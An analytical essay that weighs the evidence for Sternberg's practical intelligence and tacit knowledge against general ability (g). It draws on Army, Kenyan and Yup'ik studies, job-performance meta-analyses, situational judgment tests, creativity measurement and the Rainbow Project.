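Wagner and Sternberg (1985) and Wagner (1987) tested the tacit knowledge of business managers and academic psychologists. Hedlund and colleagues report in their review that managers with better scores had higher salaries and bigger merit raises, and that bank managers with better scores got better performance ratings. Psychologists who did well on their version had more publications and citations and worked in better departments. Later research linked salespeople's scores to how much they sold. Scores mostly correlate with such measures of success at between .3 and .5, so they account for 9% to 25% of the variation.

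That is respectable, but the studies do not show whether the knowledge or the success came first. A psychologist in a leading department, surrounded by people who publish a lot, has a better chance to learn how publishing works. The managers' test is also somewhat circular. Its experts were 13 executives above the rank of vice-president in Fortune 500 companies, and we would expect well-paid managers to resemble them a bit more than badly paid ones do.

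The most impressive figure comes from a 1990 study in which Wagner and Sternberg gave business executives a tacit-knowledge test, an IQ test and a simulation of management problems. Tacit knowledge explained 32% of the variation in simulation performance beyond what IQ explained, which is more than IQ explains of the variation in school grades. The test also predicted performance after the researchers controlled for personality. But a simulation is more like a test than a job is, so executives who know what a good manager is supposed to do can show it in both the test and the simulation, regardless of how they manage day to day.

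The Army study used ratings of officers by people who worked with them. It included 562 officers from 44 battalions: 368 platoon leaders, 163 company commanders and 31 battalion commanders. They took the military test, the civilian managers' test and a verbal ability test of analogies, synonyms and antonyms. They also rated one another's leadership in three ways: overall, in getting tasks done and in dealing with people. The results for platoon leaders are below, with signs arranged so that a positive correlation means better scores go with better ratings.

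| Measure | Correlations with superiors' ratings | Correlations with peers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Military tacit knowledge | .14 to .20 | .03 to .08 |
| Verbal analogies | .09 to .16 | −.06 to −.02 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | .03 to .05 | .04 to .12 |
| Business managers' tacit knowledge | −.06 to .03 | .00 to .09 |
| Months in the job | .05 to .07 | .01 to .03 |

On these figures, the military test by itself accounts for between 2% and 4% of the variation in superiors' ratings. It predicted two of the three ratings better than the analogies did and the third slightly worse, but with about 270 officers, these differences could be due to chance. Adding the military test to the verbal and business tests raised the explained share of variation by 2 to 4 percentage points, to a total of 4% or 5%.

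No test could have predicted these ratings very well, because each platoon leader was rated by an average of one superior and two peers, and the superiors' and peers' overall ratings correlated at only .39. But it is a little worrying that the scores correlated with superiors' ratings and hardly at all with peers'. The experts who set the standard were also senior officers, so perhaps the test partly measures how far a lieutenant already thinks like one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because company commanders' scores also correlated with ratings by peers and subordinates.

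Scores on a test of lessons learned from experience should rise with experience, but the evidence is mixed. Platoon leaders who had been in the job longer did no better. Hedlund and colleagues' review mentions studies of managers and salespeople in which people with more years of experience scored higher, but also one study of civilian managers and one of military leaders in which they scored lower. They suggest that people who learn well get promoted and so spend less time in any one post. Scores do rise with rank. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that neither a positive nor a negative correlation with years in the job would count against the theory.

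### Correlations with intelligence tests

In most of the early studies, which tested undergraduates, managers and salespeople, tacit-knowledge scores had no statistically significant correlation with verbal reasoning. A study of Air Force recruits found correlations near zero between a tacit-knowledge test for managers and four parts of the armed forces' aptitude battery, including verbal ability and mathematics. Among Army officers, the correlations with verbal reasoning ranged from near zero to .25. Another study of undergraduates found a correlation of .25 between a practical test and general intelligence. Sternberg (2024), in *Reframing Social and Emotional Development of the Gifted*, describes the correlations as generally "trivial to moderate".

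A correlation of .25 means that the two tests share about 6% of their variation. Hedlund and colleagues conclude that the tests don't measure the same thing. That is surely right, but it is also true of a typing test and a vocabulary test, so it doesn't settle whether the remaining variation in tacit-knowledge scores, once rating style and other noise are removed, reflects an ability or a collection of separate pieces of know-how.

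Results from a business school make the distinction between academic and practical ability look less clear. Researchers gave situational judgment problems, which resemble tacit-knowledge tests, and longer case studies to more than 800 MBA students in two incoming classes. In the first class, both measures predicted ratings on a consulting project, as one would expect of a practical test. But both also predicted first-year grades, even after allowing for undergraduate grades and scores on the standard admissions test. The grades alone can't settle how to interpret this. Sternberg can argue that getting good grades takes practical skill, and Grigorenko and colleagues do count knowing how to study for an exam as largely practical. A critic will think that a test that predicts grades at least partly measures ordinary academic ability.

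### Herbal medicine in a Kenyan village

The people tested in the studies described so far were nearly all students, soldiers or office workers. Sternberg's group also studied children in places where they could become very capable without doing well at school. The group reasoned that if test intelligence and practical intelligence are separate abilities, they should be easiest to tell apart there.

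Sternberg (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, reports on 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya. At any given time, most children there had parasitic infections that could interfere with their daily lives, and villagers treated illness with herbal medicines. The researchers tested how much the children knew about these medicines, and also gave them tests of academic intelligence and school achievement. Children who knew more about the medicines did no better on the academic tests, and on some they did significantly worse. This held after the researchers had allowed for the families' socioeconomic status. (With 85 children, a correlation has to reach about −.21 to be significant.)

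A negative correlation is unusual because mental tests almost always correlate positively. It rules out the idea that brighter children simply know more about everything. But the researchers' own explanation is that villagers may see time spent on schoolwork as time taken from practical skills, and vice versa. In his 2024 essay, Sternberg adds that the students the community considered adaptive tended to leave school early to work, while those who could not find work stayed on.

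If that is the explanation, the result shows very little about how many abilities there are. Suppose two twins learn equally fast, but one spends the day in class and the other with a grandmother who treats the sick. After three years, the first will do well on the vocabulary test and badly on the test of herbs, and the second will do the reverse. Enough such pairs would produce a negative correlation even if a single ability governed all their learning. Controlling for family income would not remove it, because twins share a family. Researchers would have to compare children who have had similar opportunities to learn about both school subjects and medicines.

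### Hunting and fishing knowledge in Alaska

Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues studied Yup'ik adolescents in Alaska and reported far more detail about how practical and academic scores relate. Their study covered 261 adolescents, 136 from six villages that live largely by fishing and hunting and 125 from Dillingham, a town of about 2,500 people. The villages are far apart, winter temperatures can fall to −80°F, and a young person who never learns survival skills may be in danger.

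With local residents, the researchers wrote a 36-question test on fishing, hunting, weather, plants and food preparation. One question is about a hunter who has just shot a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, and finds its front pouch full of food. The correct answer is that a storm is coming. Another is about where to set a trap for a wolverine (on a slanted tree). The researchers measured academic ability with two conventional tests. One uses shape puzzles to measure fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar material. The other, a vocabulary test, measures crystallized intelligence, which consists of learned knowledge and skills.

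The practical test covers practical subjects, but its questions lack most of the features that Sternberg and Wagner list as making a problem practical. Somebody else has formulated each question, which includes all the information needed and has one correct answer out of four. A teenager who knows in theory where to set a trap might still be bad at trapping wolverines.

To find out who was good at such things in real life, the researchers asked adults and other adolescents to compare the participants three at a time. The raters picked the best thinker, the one most respectful of elders, the best hunter among boys, and the best at sewing, cooking and keeping house among girls. Boys with a stronger reputation for hunting scored higher on both halves of the practical test, the one about the sea and rivers (r = .39) and the one about the land (r = .35). Their scores on the conventional tests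 were not significantly related to their hunting reputation. In a statistical model that included all three abilities, only practical knowledge was clearly linked to hunting.

However, neither half of the practical test significantly predicted girls' household skills in the whole sample, while some of the shape puzzles and one form of the vocabulary test did. In the villages alone, knowledge of the land modestly predicted household skills (r = .25). The test's prediction of hunting skill is useful to know but not very surprising, because many of its questions were about hunting and fishing.

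In the sample as a whole, practical scores hardly correlated with scores on the conventional tests, much as Sternberg's group had predicted. The researchers then used the model to estimate separately for the villages and the town how the underlying abilities would correlate if the tests contained no random error.

| Abilities correlated | Everyone | Villages | Dillingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical and fluid | .27 | .67 | .15 |
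| Practical and crystallized | .19 | .66 | .36 |
| Fluid and crystallized | .55 | .64 | .31 |

In the villages, practical ability correlates with each academic ability about as strongly as the two academic abilities correlate with each other. This result strongly supports *g*. The practical test should work best in the villages, because the researchers wrote it for village life and children there have the chance to learn the answers.

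The low correlations for the whole sample are largely what one would expect from mixing two unlike groups. Village adolescents averaged about 18 on the practical test, compared with about 15 for those in town, but scored lower on vocabulary. Within the villages, those who knew more about hunting and fishing also tended to know more words. In the combined sample, the difference between villages and town cancelled much of this correlation.

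The estimates of .67 and .66 are rough, however. The raw correlations in the villages were all positive but ranged only from .06 to .37. They are lower partly because the two halves of the practical test correlated at only .33, so each half is a noisy measure and the model makes a large correction. Only 175 of the 261 adolescents took both conventional tests. Grigorenko and colleagues had no standard errors for these correlations and want the finding replicated before anyone relies on it. Their advice is sensible, but it applies equally to low correlations in samples of this size.

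### The critics, and Sternberg's answers

Psychologists first argued about tacit knowledge at length in 1993. Sternberg and Wagner had attacked the view that general ability (g) is most of what matters at work. Arthur Jensen, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, and Malcolm Ree and James Earles defended it. Ree and Earles (1993) stated their position in the title of their paper, *g Is to Psychology What Carbon Is to Chemistry*.

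Ten years later the journal *Intelligence* devoted much of an issue to the dispute. It printed a 55-page critique by Gottfredson, a 15-page reply by Sternberg and a 10-page rejoinder by Gottfredson. In the same issue, Sternberg and Nathan Brody debated a different test, Sternberg's own measure of analytical, creative and practical abilities. Riot IQ, which sells IQ tests and so is not neutral, cites Brody to support the claim that analyses of Sternberg's data often reveal *g* rather than a separate practical ability. That is a problem for the triarchic theory, but it does not settle what tacit-knowledge tests measure.

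**Able samples.** *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance*, a 2001 review by Michael McDaniel and colleagues, suggests that the managers' test may have appeared unrelated to intelligence because the researchers had used Yale undergraduates, which would be a case of range restriction. Critics can make a similar complaint about samples of executives and officers.

Range restriction can explain why the officers' correlations were modest, but not why other studies found almost nothing. If the standard deviation of IQ in a sample is 10 instead of the usual 15, correcting for range restriction raises a correlation of .25 to about .36. If it is 7.5, the corrected correlation is about .46, which would be hard to call trivial. But the same corrections raise a correlation of .05 only to .07 or .10. The Air Force recruits were also less highly selected than Yale students, though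 the armed forces do use the same test battery to select recruits. A better explanation for the recruits' results may be that few of them have managed anybody, so their answers to a managers' test could be mostly guesses.

Sternberg's group concedes that range restriction may have lowered the correlations. In a footnote to the Army report, Hedlund and colleagues reply that the ranges they tested may be the ones that matter, since they cover the people organisations actually deal with. This is a good answer for an employer such as the Army, which wants to know which of its officers will lead well, not how they compare with people who could never have become officers. But it fails as a defence of the theory, because whether practical ability is distinct from *g* is a question about people in general.

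Gottfredson accuses Sternberg and his colleagues of creating an "illusion of evidence" by reporting results selectively, and says that most of their studies of tacit knowledge are poorly documented. Their publications offer some support for the charge of selective reporting. The later review gives the gain in the Army study as 4% to 6% beyond verbal ability, but the original tables for platoon leaders, by far the largest group, show 2 to 4 points. The abstract of the Yup'ik study presents the findings as strengthening the case for several abilities but omits the correlations of .67 and .66.

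The researchers did, however, publish these numbers. The Army and Yup'ik papers include sample questions, full correlation tables and frank paragraphs about their weaknesses. The charge of poor documentation therefore does not fit these two studies, and "selective emphasis" would describe their reporting more fairly. A reader who relies on the abstracts and reviews will still get too favourable an impression.

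In his 2003 reply, Sternberg defended tacit knowledge as part of a broader research program on the triarchic theory, but Gottfredson did not accept in her rejoinder that this answered the critique. The following year, Grigorenko and colleagues also appealed to the whole body of work, writing that any of the findings may be open to criticism but that the studies have different strengths and weaknesses and support the same conclusion. This is a good argument when the weaknesses are different. The Kenyan study, for example, does not depend on a sample of Yale students. But the Kenyan, Yup'ik and Army studies all measure what people have learned about one way of life and not how quickly they learned it, so adding more studies like them would not remove that limitation.

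A study of Russian adults, which the same authors cite, found that practical intelligence predicted mental and physical health better than analytical intelligence did. This study has a different weakness, which is that the researchers measured practical intelligence partly by people's ratings of their own behaviour, and physical health by asking people about it. People who generally think well of themselves will tend to report that they cope well and that they feel well.

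**Job knowledge.** Schmidt and Hunter argued that tacit knowledge is part of job knowledge, which industrial psychologists had studied for years. On their account, people with higher general ability learn more about their jobs, and that knowledge helps them do the work, so there is no need to propose another kind of intelligence.

Evidence about age fits this reading fairly well. In a 1981 study that Grigorenko and colleagues describe, scores on a conventional reasoning test fell steadily after age 20, while scores on everyday problems rose until people were in their forties and fifties. Sternberg's side treats this as a sign of two abilities. But in a similar study from 1987, crystallized ability and practical ability both rose until about age 70. Knowledge accumulates with age, including vocabulary, which has always been part of IQ tests.

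Sternberg's first answer is that psychologists have most often used "intelligence" to mean adaptation to one's surroundings, so knowledge that keeps people alive in Alaska counts. This is partly a dispute about a word, and settling it would not show whether a good hunter would also be good at running an office. His second, stronger answer is that conventional tests measure learned knowledge too, and it seems arbitrary to count knowledge of a rare word as intelligence but exclude knowledge of what a ptarmigan's full pouch means.

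Supporters of *g* can say that they count vocabulary as a sign of intelligence because it correlates with reasoning about unfamiliar material. But by that standard, knowledge of hunting also counts, at least in the Yup'ik villages. Its correlation with such reasoning would then be evidence for one general ability and against a separate practical one.

The low correlations in other studies are a problem for Schmidt and Hunter, though. If general ability determines how much people learn about their jobs, tests of that knowledge should correlate substantially with IQ, and several did not. The critics have to attribute this to range restriction, poor tests or unequal opportunities to learn. These explanations are all plausible, but so far they have been made after the fact. Pooled results from many situational judgment tests, which the next section covers, are a better guide than any single study.

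In his 2024 essay, Sternberg argues that IQ tests help create the success they are said to predict. Universities and firms use tests of general ability, directly or indirectly, to decide whom to let in. High scorers then get better opportunities and do better, which psychologists count as proof that the tests predict success. Sternberg is right that this inflates some correlations, especially those with income and prestige. But the early studies of tacit knowledge also used salary and the employer's prestige as measures of success. Selection by test also does less to explain why ability would predict how well people perform once they are in the same job.

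For someone choosing among applicants, much of this matters less than whether the test adds to the information already available. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) notes that measures of practical intelligence tend not to be useful when they duplicate cognitive tests. The military test did not duplicate the verbal test, and its gain of a few percentage points could be useful if the Army must choose among hundreds of candidates.

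### Evidence for a general practical ability

Riot IQ also summarises Gottfredson's objection that practical intelligence must be both specific to a context and general across contexts, which looks like a contradiction. Sternberg's theory can avoid the contradiction if the knowledge is specific but the ability to acquire it is general, much as some people learn any language quickly, whether Finnish or Swahili. In that case, scores on tests for different fields should correlate for reasons other than IQ.

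The Army study offers Sternberg some support, and critics ought to take it seriously. Platoon leaders who did well on the military test also tended to do well on the test for business managers (r = .36). Verbal ability explains very little of this, because the military test correlated with the analogies at only .18 and the business test at .16. If the analogies captured everything the two tests had in common, the tests would correlate at only about .03 (.18 × .16).

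Other explanations are possible. On both tests, people rate responses on a scale and are scored by how far their ratings are from those of experts, so a cautious rater like Anna has an advantage over a bold one like Ben. The correction for rating style reduces that advantage on the military test, but probably does not remove it. The verbal test may also be too narrow a measure of *g*, since its two parts correlated at only .41.

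The ratings by superiors and peers are harder to reconcile with a general practical ability. If such an ability made some platoon leaders more effective, and both tests measured it about equally well, the business test should have predicted the superiors' ratings about as well as the military test did, but it predicted none of them. Among battalion commanders, whose work is closer to a manager's, scores on the business test correlated with subordinates' ratings, but the sample included only 31 commanders.

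## How well intelligence tests predict performance at work

Most studies of tacit knowledge tested at most a few hundred people in one occupation. Research on intelligence tests and work is far larger, and psychologists usually summarise it by meta-analysis, which pools many studies into an average correlation. In the most influential meta-analysis, published in 1998, Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between *g* and job performance at .51. A 2022 re-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues put it at .31. Test scores therefore predict about a quarter of the variation in job performance by the first estimate and about a tenth by the second. Practical intelligence could account for some of the remaining variation, but these correlations don't show that it does.

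### Why the estimates differ

The correlation of .51 is a statistically corrected estimate, not an observed value. Hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of about .2 to .3, according to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, and Schmidt and Hunter's statistical corrections roughly doubled them. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* (Kato and Scherbaum, 2023) reports that the uncorrected average in the 2022 re-analysis is .24.

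Both teams corrected for unreliable ratings. Most studies measure performance by asking a supervisor to rate the employee, and supervisors often disagree about the same person. Researchers therefore divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability (the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees). Sackett and colleagues used a reliability of .60, which raises the observed correlation from .24 to .24/√.60 = .31, and made no other correction.

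Schmidt and Hunter's figure includes a correction for range restriction as well. The usual formula, for people selected on the test itself, is

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)),

where r is the observed correlation and U is the spread (standard deviation) of scores in the population divided by the spread in the sample. Suppose r is .25 and scores spread 1.5 times as widely in the population as in the sample. The top line is 1.5 × .25 = .375. In the bottom line, .25² × (1.5² − 1) is about .078, and the square root of 1.078 is 1.038. The corrected correlation is .375/1.038, or about .36.

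The dispute is about which value of U to use in the formula. Hunter's data came from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that US employment offices used for career guidance. Hunter did not know the spread of applicants' scores, so he used the spread among employees pooled from many jobs, which was about 1.5 times the spread within a typical job.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that in about 80% of studies in this field, researchers tested people the employer had already hired by other means. Such selection narrows the spread of test scores only slightly. Suppose a firm hires the top tenth of its applicants by interview, and interview scores correlate with IQ at .50. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the IQs of those hired will spread about 89% as widely as the applicants' IQs.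 A ratio of 1.5 between the applicants' spread and that of those hired would mean a figure of only 67%, which would require interview scores to correlate with IQ at about .82.

Two papers also give direct evidence against Hunter's ratio. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, calculated a ratio of about 1.3 from the original GATB reports. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, applied Hunter's method to a newer set of GATB studies of about 38,000 people. They got 1.06 after reducing the pooled spread by 10%, because applicants for one kind of job vary a little less than the whole workforce. Without that reduction, the ratio was about 1.18. The table shows the result of applying the formula to .31 with each ratio.

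| Source of the ratio | Ratio for the whole workforce | Corrected for the whole workforce | Corrected for one job's applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sackett and colleagues, newer studies | 1.18 | .36 | .33 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, older studies | 1.30 | .39 | .36 |
| Hunter, older studies | 1.50 | .44 | .40 |

Even with Hunter's ratio, the .31 rises only to .44, close to the average of .45 that Hunter reported across all jobs. The .51 is higher because it is for jobs of medium complexity, as Kulikowski (2023) points out in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, while the .31 mixes jobs of every kind. Part of the gap between .31 and .51 therefore comes from which jobs the researchers counted.

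### The case for the higher figure

Kulikowski argues that employers select for ability even without a test. They ask for qualifications and hold interviews, which favour able people, and workers move towards jobs that suit their ability. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, also defend ability tests but doubt that this sorting explains Hunter's ratio. They point out that most of the GATB jobs were entry-level, that only 4% of the studies concerned jobs that required a degree, and that people are poor judges of their own ability.

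Cucina and Hayes also defend the ratio by arguing that an employment office advises people who might take almost any job, so it makes sense to ask how well the test would predict performance across the whole workforce. This is a good argument, and it also applies to the dispute about practical intelligence, which is about people in general. The relevant values for that dispute are in the table's whole-workforce column, and they range from .36 to .44. Defenders can get higher estimates with a newer formula for people selected on something other than the test, which raised Hunter's estimate for medium-complexity jobs from .50 to .62. But the formula needs the same ratio, so it can't show which ratio is right.

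*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds that not knowing the ratio is no reason to treat it as 1. It also cites a 1984 meta-analysis in which studies of current employees and studies of applicants found similar correlations, which suggests similar restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that their critics quoted only half of the relevant sentence. The meta-analysis's average correlation was .34 for current employees, .30 for applicants hired without using the test, and .26 for applicants hired using it. One would expect this pattern if restriction is worst where employers use the test itself to choose whom to hire.

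The newest data show an even lower correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pools 153 samples from this century and gives .16 before correction and .22 after. Critics of an early version suspected that many of the studies were designed to promote a rival test. Sackett and colleagues found that studies showing an advantage for a rival test gave much the same correlation for *g* as the others. In 2025, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues again made the case for using ability tests to select people, in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

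For the workforce as a whole, a correlation in the high .30s seems a reasonable reading of the older data, though the true value today may well be lower. The correlation also varies widely between kinds of job, and even more between ways of measuring performance.

### Kinds of outcome and kinds of job

Salgado and Moscoso pooled 630 GATB samples from 1950 to 1985 and analyzed five outcomes separately. Their results are below, with observed correlations first and correlations corrected for unreliability and range restriction in brackets.

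| Outcome | Low-complexity jobs | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades in training | – | .39 (.64) | .34 (.62) |
| Instructors' ratings in training | .36 (.55) | .34 (.53) | .39 (.60) |
| Work-sample tests | .25 (.40) | .31 (.55) | – |
| Supervisors' ratings | .20 (.34) | .27 (.44) | .28 (.50) |
| Production records | .12 (.20) | .21 (.37) | – |

The figures for work samples in simple jobs and for instructors' ratings in complex jobs are each based on only two studies.

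Intelligence tests best predict performance on whatever most resembles school. They predict work-sample tests, in which the employee does a piece of the job under observation, less well, and ratings and records of everyday work least well. Cucina and Hayes found a similar gap in another set of studies, where *g* correlated at .49 with hands-on tests but at only .27 with supervisors' ratings. They take this as a sign that ratings are a poor measure of performance, because office politics affects them and some supervisors see little of the work. They are surely partly right, but production records don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, and *g* predicts those worst of all.

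Sternberg could cite this pattern as support for his view, because a soldier who fixes a broken radio while an observer ticks off the steps is doing real work, but on a problem that somebody else has chosen and defined. Sackett and colleagues offer another explanation. People try hard for an hour under observation, but their performance over a year also depends on how hard they usually try, which intelligence tests do not measure.

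Comparing jobs of different complexity tests Gottfredson's view that *g* should matter more as tasks become more complex. It clearly matters more in medium-complexity jobs than in simple ones. But between medium and high complexity, its observed correlation with supervisors' ratings rises only from .27 to .28. The corrected correlation rises from .44 to .50, mainly because of a larger correction for range restriction. The complexity ratings are also based on what workers do with data and things, so they barely reflect the messy problems with people that Sternberg has in mind.

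Work has become more complex, yet in recent figures *g* appears to predict job performance less well, which Cucina and Hayes see as a paradox. Sackett and colleagues suggest that this is because manufacturing has shrunk and employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as part of performance. If so, supervisors are rewarding something that intelligence tests predict less well, which could just as easily be an agreeable temperament as practical intelligence.

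### Situational judgment tests

Employers have used situational judgment tests far more widely than the similar tacit-knowledge tests. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the average correlation between situational judgment tests and job performance is .26 after correction, a little below the .31 for *g*. They also estimate that the true correlation is above .11 in about nine settings out of ten.

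It is less clear what situational judgment tests measure than whether they predict performance. According to the blogger alextwatson, in *Psychometric Testing in Hiring*, meta-analyses by Michael McDaniel and colleagues established that the tests predict performance, and later research showed that the instructions matter. Tests that ask what a candidate *should* do correlate more with cognitive ability, and tests that ask what the candidate *would* do correlate more with personality. Sternberg's group asks people to rate how good each response is, so their tests belong with the *should* kind, which correlates more with *g*.

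How much a second test adds depends heavily on its correlation with the first. For two tests, the share of variation they explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with performance and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Take some invented numbers. An intelligence test correlates with performance at .30 and a situational judgment test at .25, so alone they explain 9% and about 6%. If the two tests are unrelated, together they explain about 15%. If they correlate at .30, the top line is .09 + .0625 − .045 = .1075. Dividing by .91 gives about 11.8%, so the judgment test adds nearly three percentage points. If they correlate at .60, it adds less than one.

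Kell and Lang (2017) explain in *Specific Abilities in the Workplace* that the order in which researchers enter the tests also matters. In the invented example with a correlation of .30, the intelligence test accounts for 9 points if it is entered first, and the judgment test adds 2.8. If the judgment test is entered first, it accounts for 6.3 points and the intelligence test adds 5.6. The tests share about 3.4 points, and the usual practice of entering *g* first assigns them all to *g*, though nothing in the data requires that order. Sternberg's side can fairly complain that incremental validity understates whatever overlaps with *g*.

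The judgment test does worse when more predictors are included. Sackett and colleagues combined it with tests of *g*, conscientiousness and integrity, a structured interview and a questionnaire about the applicant's past. The formula that best predicted performance from all six gave the judgment test a slightly negative weight (−.13). The judgment test overlaps with the other five, so its score is useful mainly for correcting their errors, and the negative weight does not mean that good judgment harms performance. An employer who already has the other five scores gains little from the judgment test. *g* also adds little in this analysis, since leaving it out lowers the combined correlation only from .61 to .56.

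### What the tests leave unexplained

Even a correlation of .51 leaves about 74% of the variation in job performance unexplained, and .31 leaves about 90%. These figures don't show that practical intelligence accounts for most of the rest, because the same argument could be made for any other ability. The unexplained part is everything that intelligence tests failed to predict, and researchers already know some of what it contains.

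Much of the variation in performance ratings that *g* doesn't explain is noise. Corrected correlations adjust for this noise, but in the raw ratings *g* explains about 6% of the variation (.24²). If the reliability of the ratings is .60, another 40% is disagreement between supervisors, which no test of the employee could predict. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, discuss a claim by Foster and colleagues that only a quarter of the variation in ratings reflects the person rated. Oh and Le think a quarter is much too low, since studies usually find a reliability of .50 to .60. If Foster and colleagues were right, though, *g* would explain about 23% of the variation that reflects the employee.

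Luck also affects measured output. Hunter and colleagues found that in jobs without piece rates, a single week's output had a reliability of .55, while output over 30 weeks had a reliability of .97, so short-term luck mostly averages out. But a salesperson with a rich district will sell more every month, so the sales figures will look reliable even though they partly reflect luck.

Sackett and colleagues also give correlations with performance for conscientiousness (.21, or .25 if the questions are about behaviour at work) and for how well a person's interests suit the job (.24). Leutner and Chamorro-Premuzic (2018), in *Stronger Together*, note that most personality traits have only trivial links with intelligence, so nearly all of what they predict is variation in performance that *g* does not explain. Some of these qualities might help a person do well on Sternberg's tests, but few people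 would call diligence a kind of intelligence.

Squaring the correlation also exaggerates the gap for practical purposes, as Oh and Le stress. If an employer hires people who score one standard deviation above average on a test with a correlation of .31, their performance will on average be .31 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect test, it would be one full standard deviation above. A test that explains only 10% of the variance in performance therefore delivers 31% of the gain from a perfect test.

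Experience is the most interesting candidate, because tacit knowledge is supposed to come from it. Years in a job barely predict performance (.07), but tests of job knowledge correlate with it at .40, more strongly than *g* does. Cucina and Hayes calculate that these tests also correlate with *g* at about .50. In the two-test formula, these figures suggest that job knowledge adds about eight percentage points to the variance in performance that *g* explains, while *g* adds less than two to what job knowledge explains. The calculation is rough because the three correlations come from different sets of studies.

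Both sides can accept this result. Schmidt and Hunter can attribute the knowledge to *g*, and Sternberg can attribute it to an ability to learn from experience that intelligence tests largely miss. Correlations between scores collected at one time can't show which explanation is right, even when a meta-analysis pools many studies, because the scores measure how much people know but not how they learned it.

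## Creativity in people and in AI systems

Nearly every test described so far compares answers with an answer key or with experts' ratings, so a candidate who notices something the experts missed loses points for it. This method does not suit creativity, the third ability in Sternberg's triarchic theory, because psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both new and useful, and nobody can list the new ideas in advance. Psychologists have developed other measures of creativity, all with serious weaknesses, and AI systems now score well on several of these measures. AI systems have also begun to prove famous mathematical conjectures by methods that surprise experts, which is much better evidence of originality than a test score.

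### Scoring answers that nobody foresaw

Suppose children taking a test must pick the word that does not belong from apple, pear, carrot and plum. The answer key lists carrot. A child who picks plum, because it is the only one with a stone, has reasoned correctly and perhaps more originally than the rest of the class, but gets no marks. Accepting plum as well would not help much, because another child may have a good reason for pear.

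Divergent-thinking tests have no answer key. The most common is the Alternate Uses Task, which asks people for creative uses of an everyday object such as a rope or a brick. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, explain that researchers traditionally score it for fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (how varied they are) and originality. Someone who suggests using a brick to build a wall, a shed and a barbecue would score three for fluency but low for flexibility, because all three ideas involve building something.

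Researchers score originality by measuring how rare an idea is, asking judges to rate it, or using software that estimates the distance in meaning between an object and a proposed use for it. The software is cheap and consistent, but it measures only newness, so it can give a high score to a useless idea, such as filing a tax return with a candle.

Psychologists also ask people to make something, such as a cartoon caption or a short story, and have several judges rate the results independently. This is closer to how people assess creative work outside the laboratory, though the score depends on who the judges are.

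These creativity measures don't correlate strongly with one another, and Carolus and colleagues warn against treating them as interchangeable. *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks* (Vinchon, Gironnay and Lubart, 2024) reports that even within one test battery for children and adolescents, scores on different parts correlate at only .24 on average. Scores on parts of an intelligence test usually correlate more strongly. So there is less reason to believe in a general creative ability than in *g*, and a high score on one creativity test is weak evidence of creativity elsewhere.

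### The Rainbow Project

Sternberg's best-known attempt to test the three abilities in his theory together was the Rainbow Project. Its funding came from the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, the main American college admission test. *The Rainbow Project* (2006) describes the SAT as a good predictor of college performance, with room for improvement. The sample was about 1,000 students at 15 institutions, 793 of them in their first year of college.

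The students answered multiple-choice questions on analytical, creative and practical problems. For the creative tasks, they also wrote captions for cartoons and made up stories, and judges rated both. The story titles included "The Octopus's Sneakers" and "35,381", according to the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine. For the practical tasks, the students rated possible solutions to everyday problems, much as in a situational judgment test.

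SAT scores alone predicted about 10% of the variation in first-year college grades, and SAT scores and the Rainbow tests together predicted about 20%. When the researchers also included school grades, adding the Rainbow tests raised the figure from about 16% to about 25%. Differences between ethnic groups were also smaller on the new tests. The percentages measure what the tests add to the SAT, although early press reports suggested that the tests predicted grades better than the SAT did. Sternberg told Diverse Education, in *Yale Researchers' New SAT Test Could Better Predict College Success*, that the tests would augment the SAT and not replace it.

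Nine percentage points is a large gain, more than twice what the Army's tacit-knowledge test added for platoon leaders. But for several reasons, the gain may be smaller than it looks, and it may not come from the abilities in Sternberg's theory.

Many students took only some of the tests, so the researchers had to estimate the results from incomplete data. Adding even worthless predictors raises the share of variation explained, and the increase is larger when there is less data. Ten worthless tests would add about one percentage point by chance with complete data on 793 students, and about four with complete data on only 200. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it may explain some of it. The share explained before the tests were added was also low, probably because of range restriction.

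The practical tests added only a little to the prediction, even though the researchers entered them before the creative tasks, an order that favoured the practical tests. Most of the rest of the gain came from the creative tasks. The project is therefore rather disappointing as evidence for practical intelligence.

The tests also failed to separate the three abilities cleanly. Students who did well on the multiple-choice questions for one ability tended to do well on those for the other two, and a factor analysis put all three sets of questions on a single factor. The questions came from Sternberg's earlier test, which Brody had criticised on similar grounds. Sternberg's group replied that multiple-choice questions measure much the same thing whatever their subject, so testers need captions, stories and other formats to measure creative and practical ability. If they are right, the separate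 factors could reflect formats rather than abilities. Students who write good stories probably also write good essays, which count towards college grades.

An independent study led by Schmitt (2009) supports part of Sternberg's case. Admission test scores and school grades were the main predictors of students' grades at the end of four years of college, but a situational judgment test and a background questionnaire improved the prediction. The students took these extra tests only for research, after they had enrolled, so unlike applicants competing for a place, they had no reason to exaggerate.

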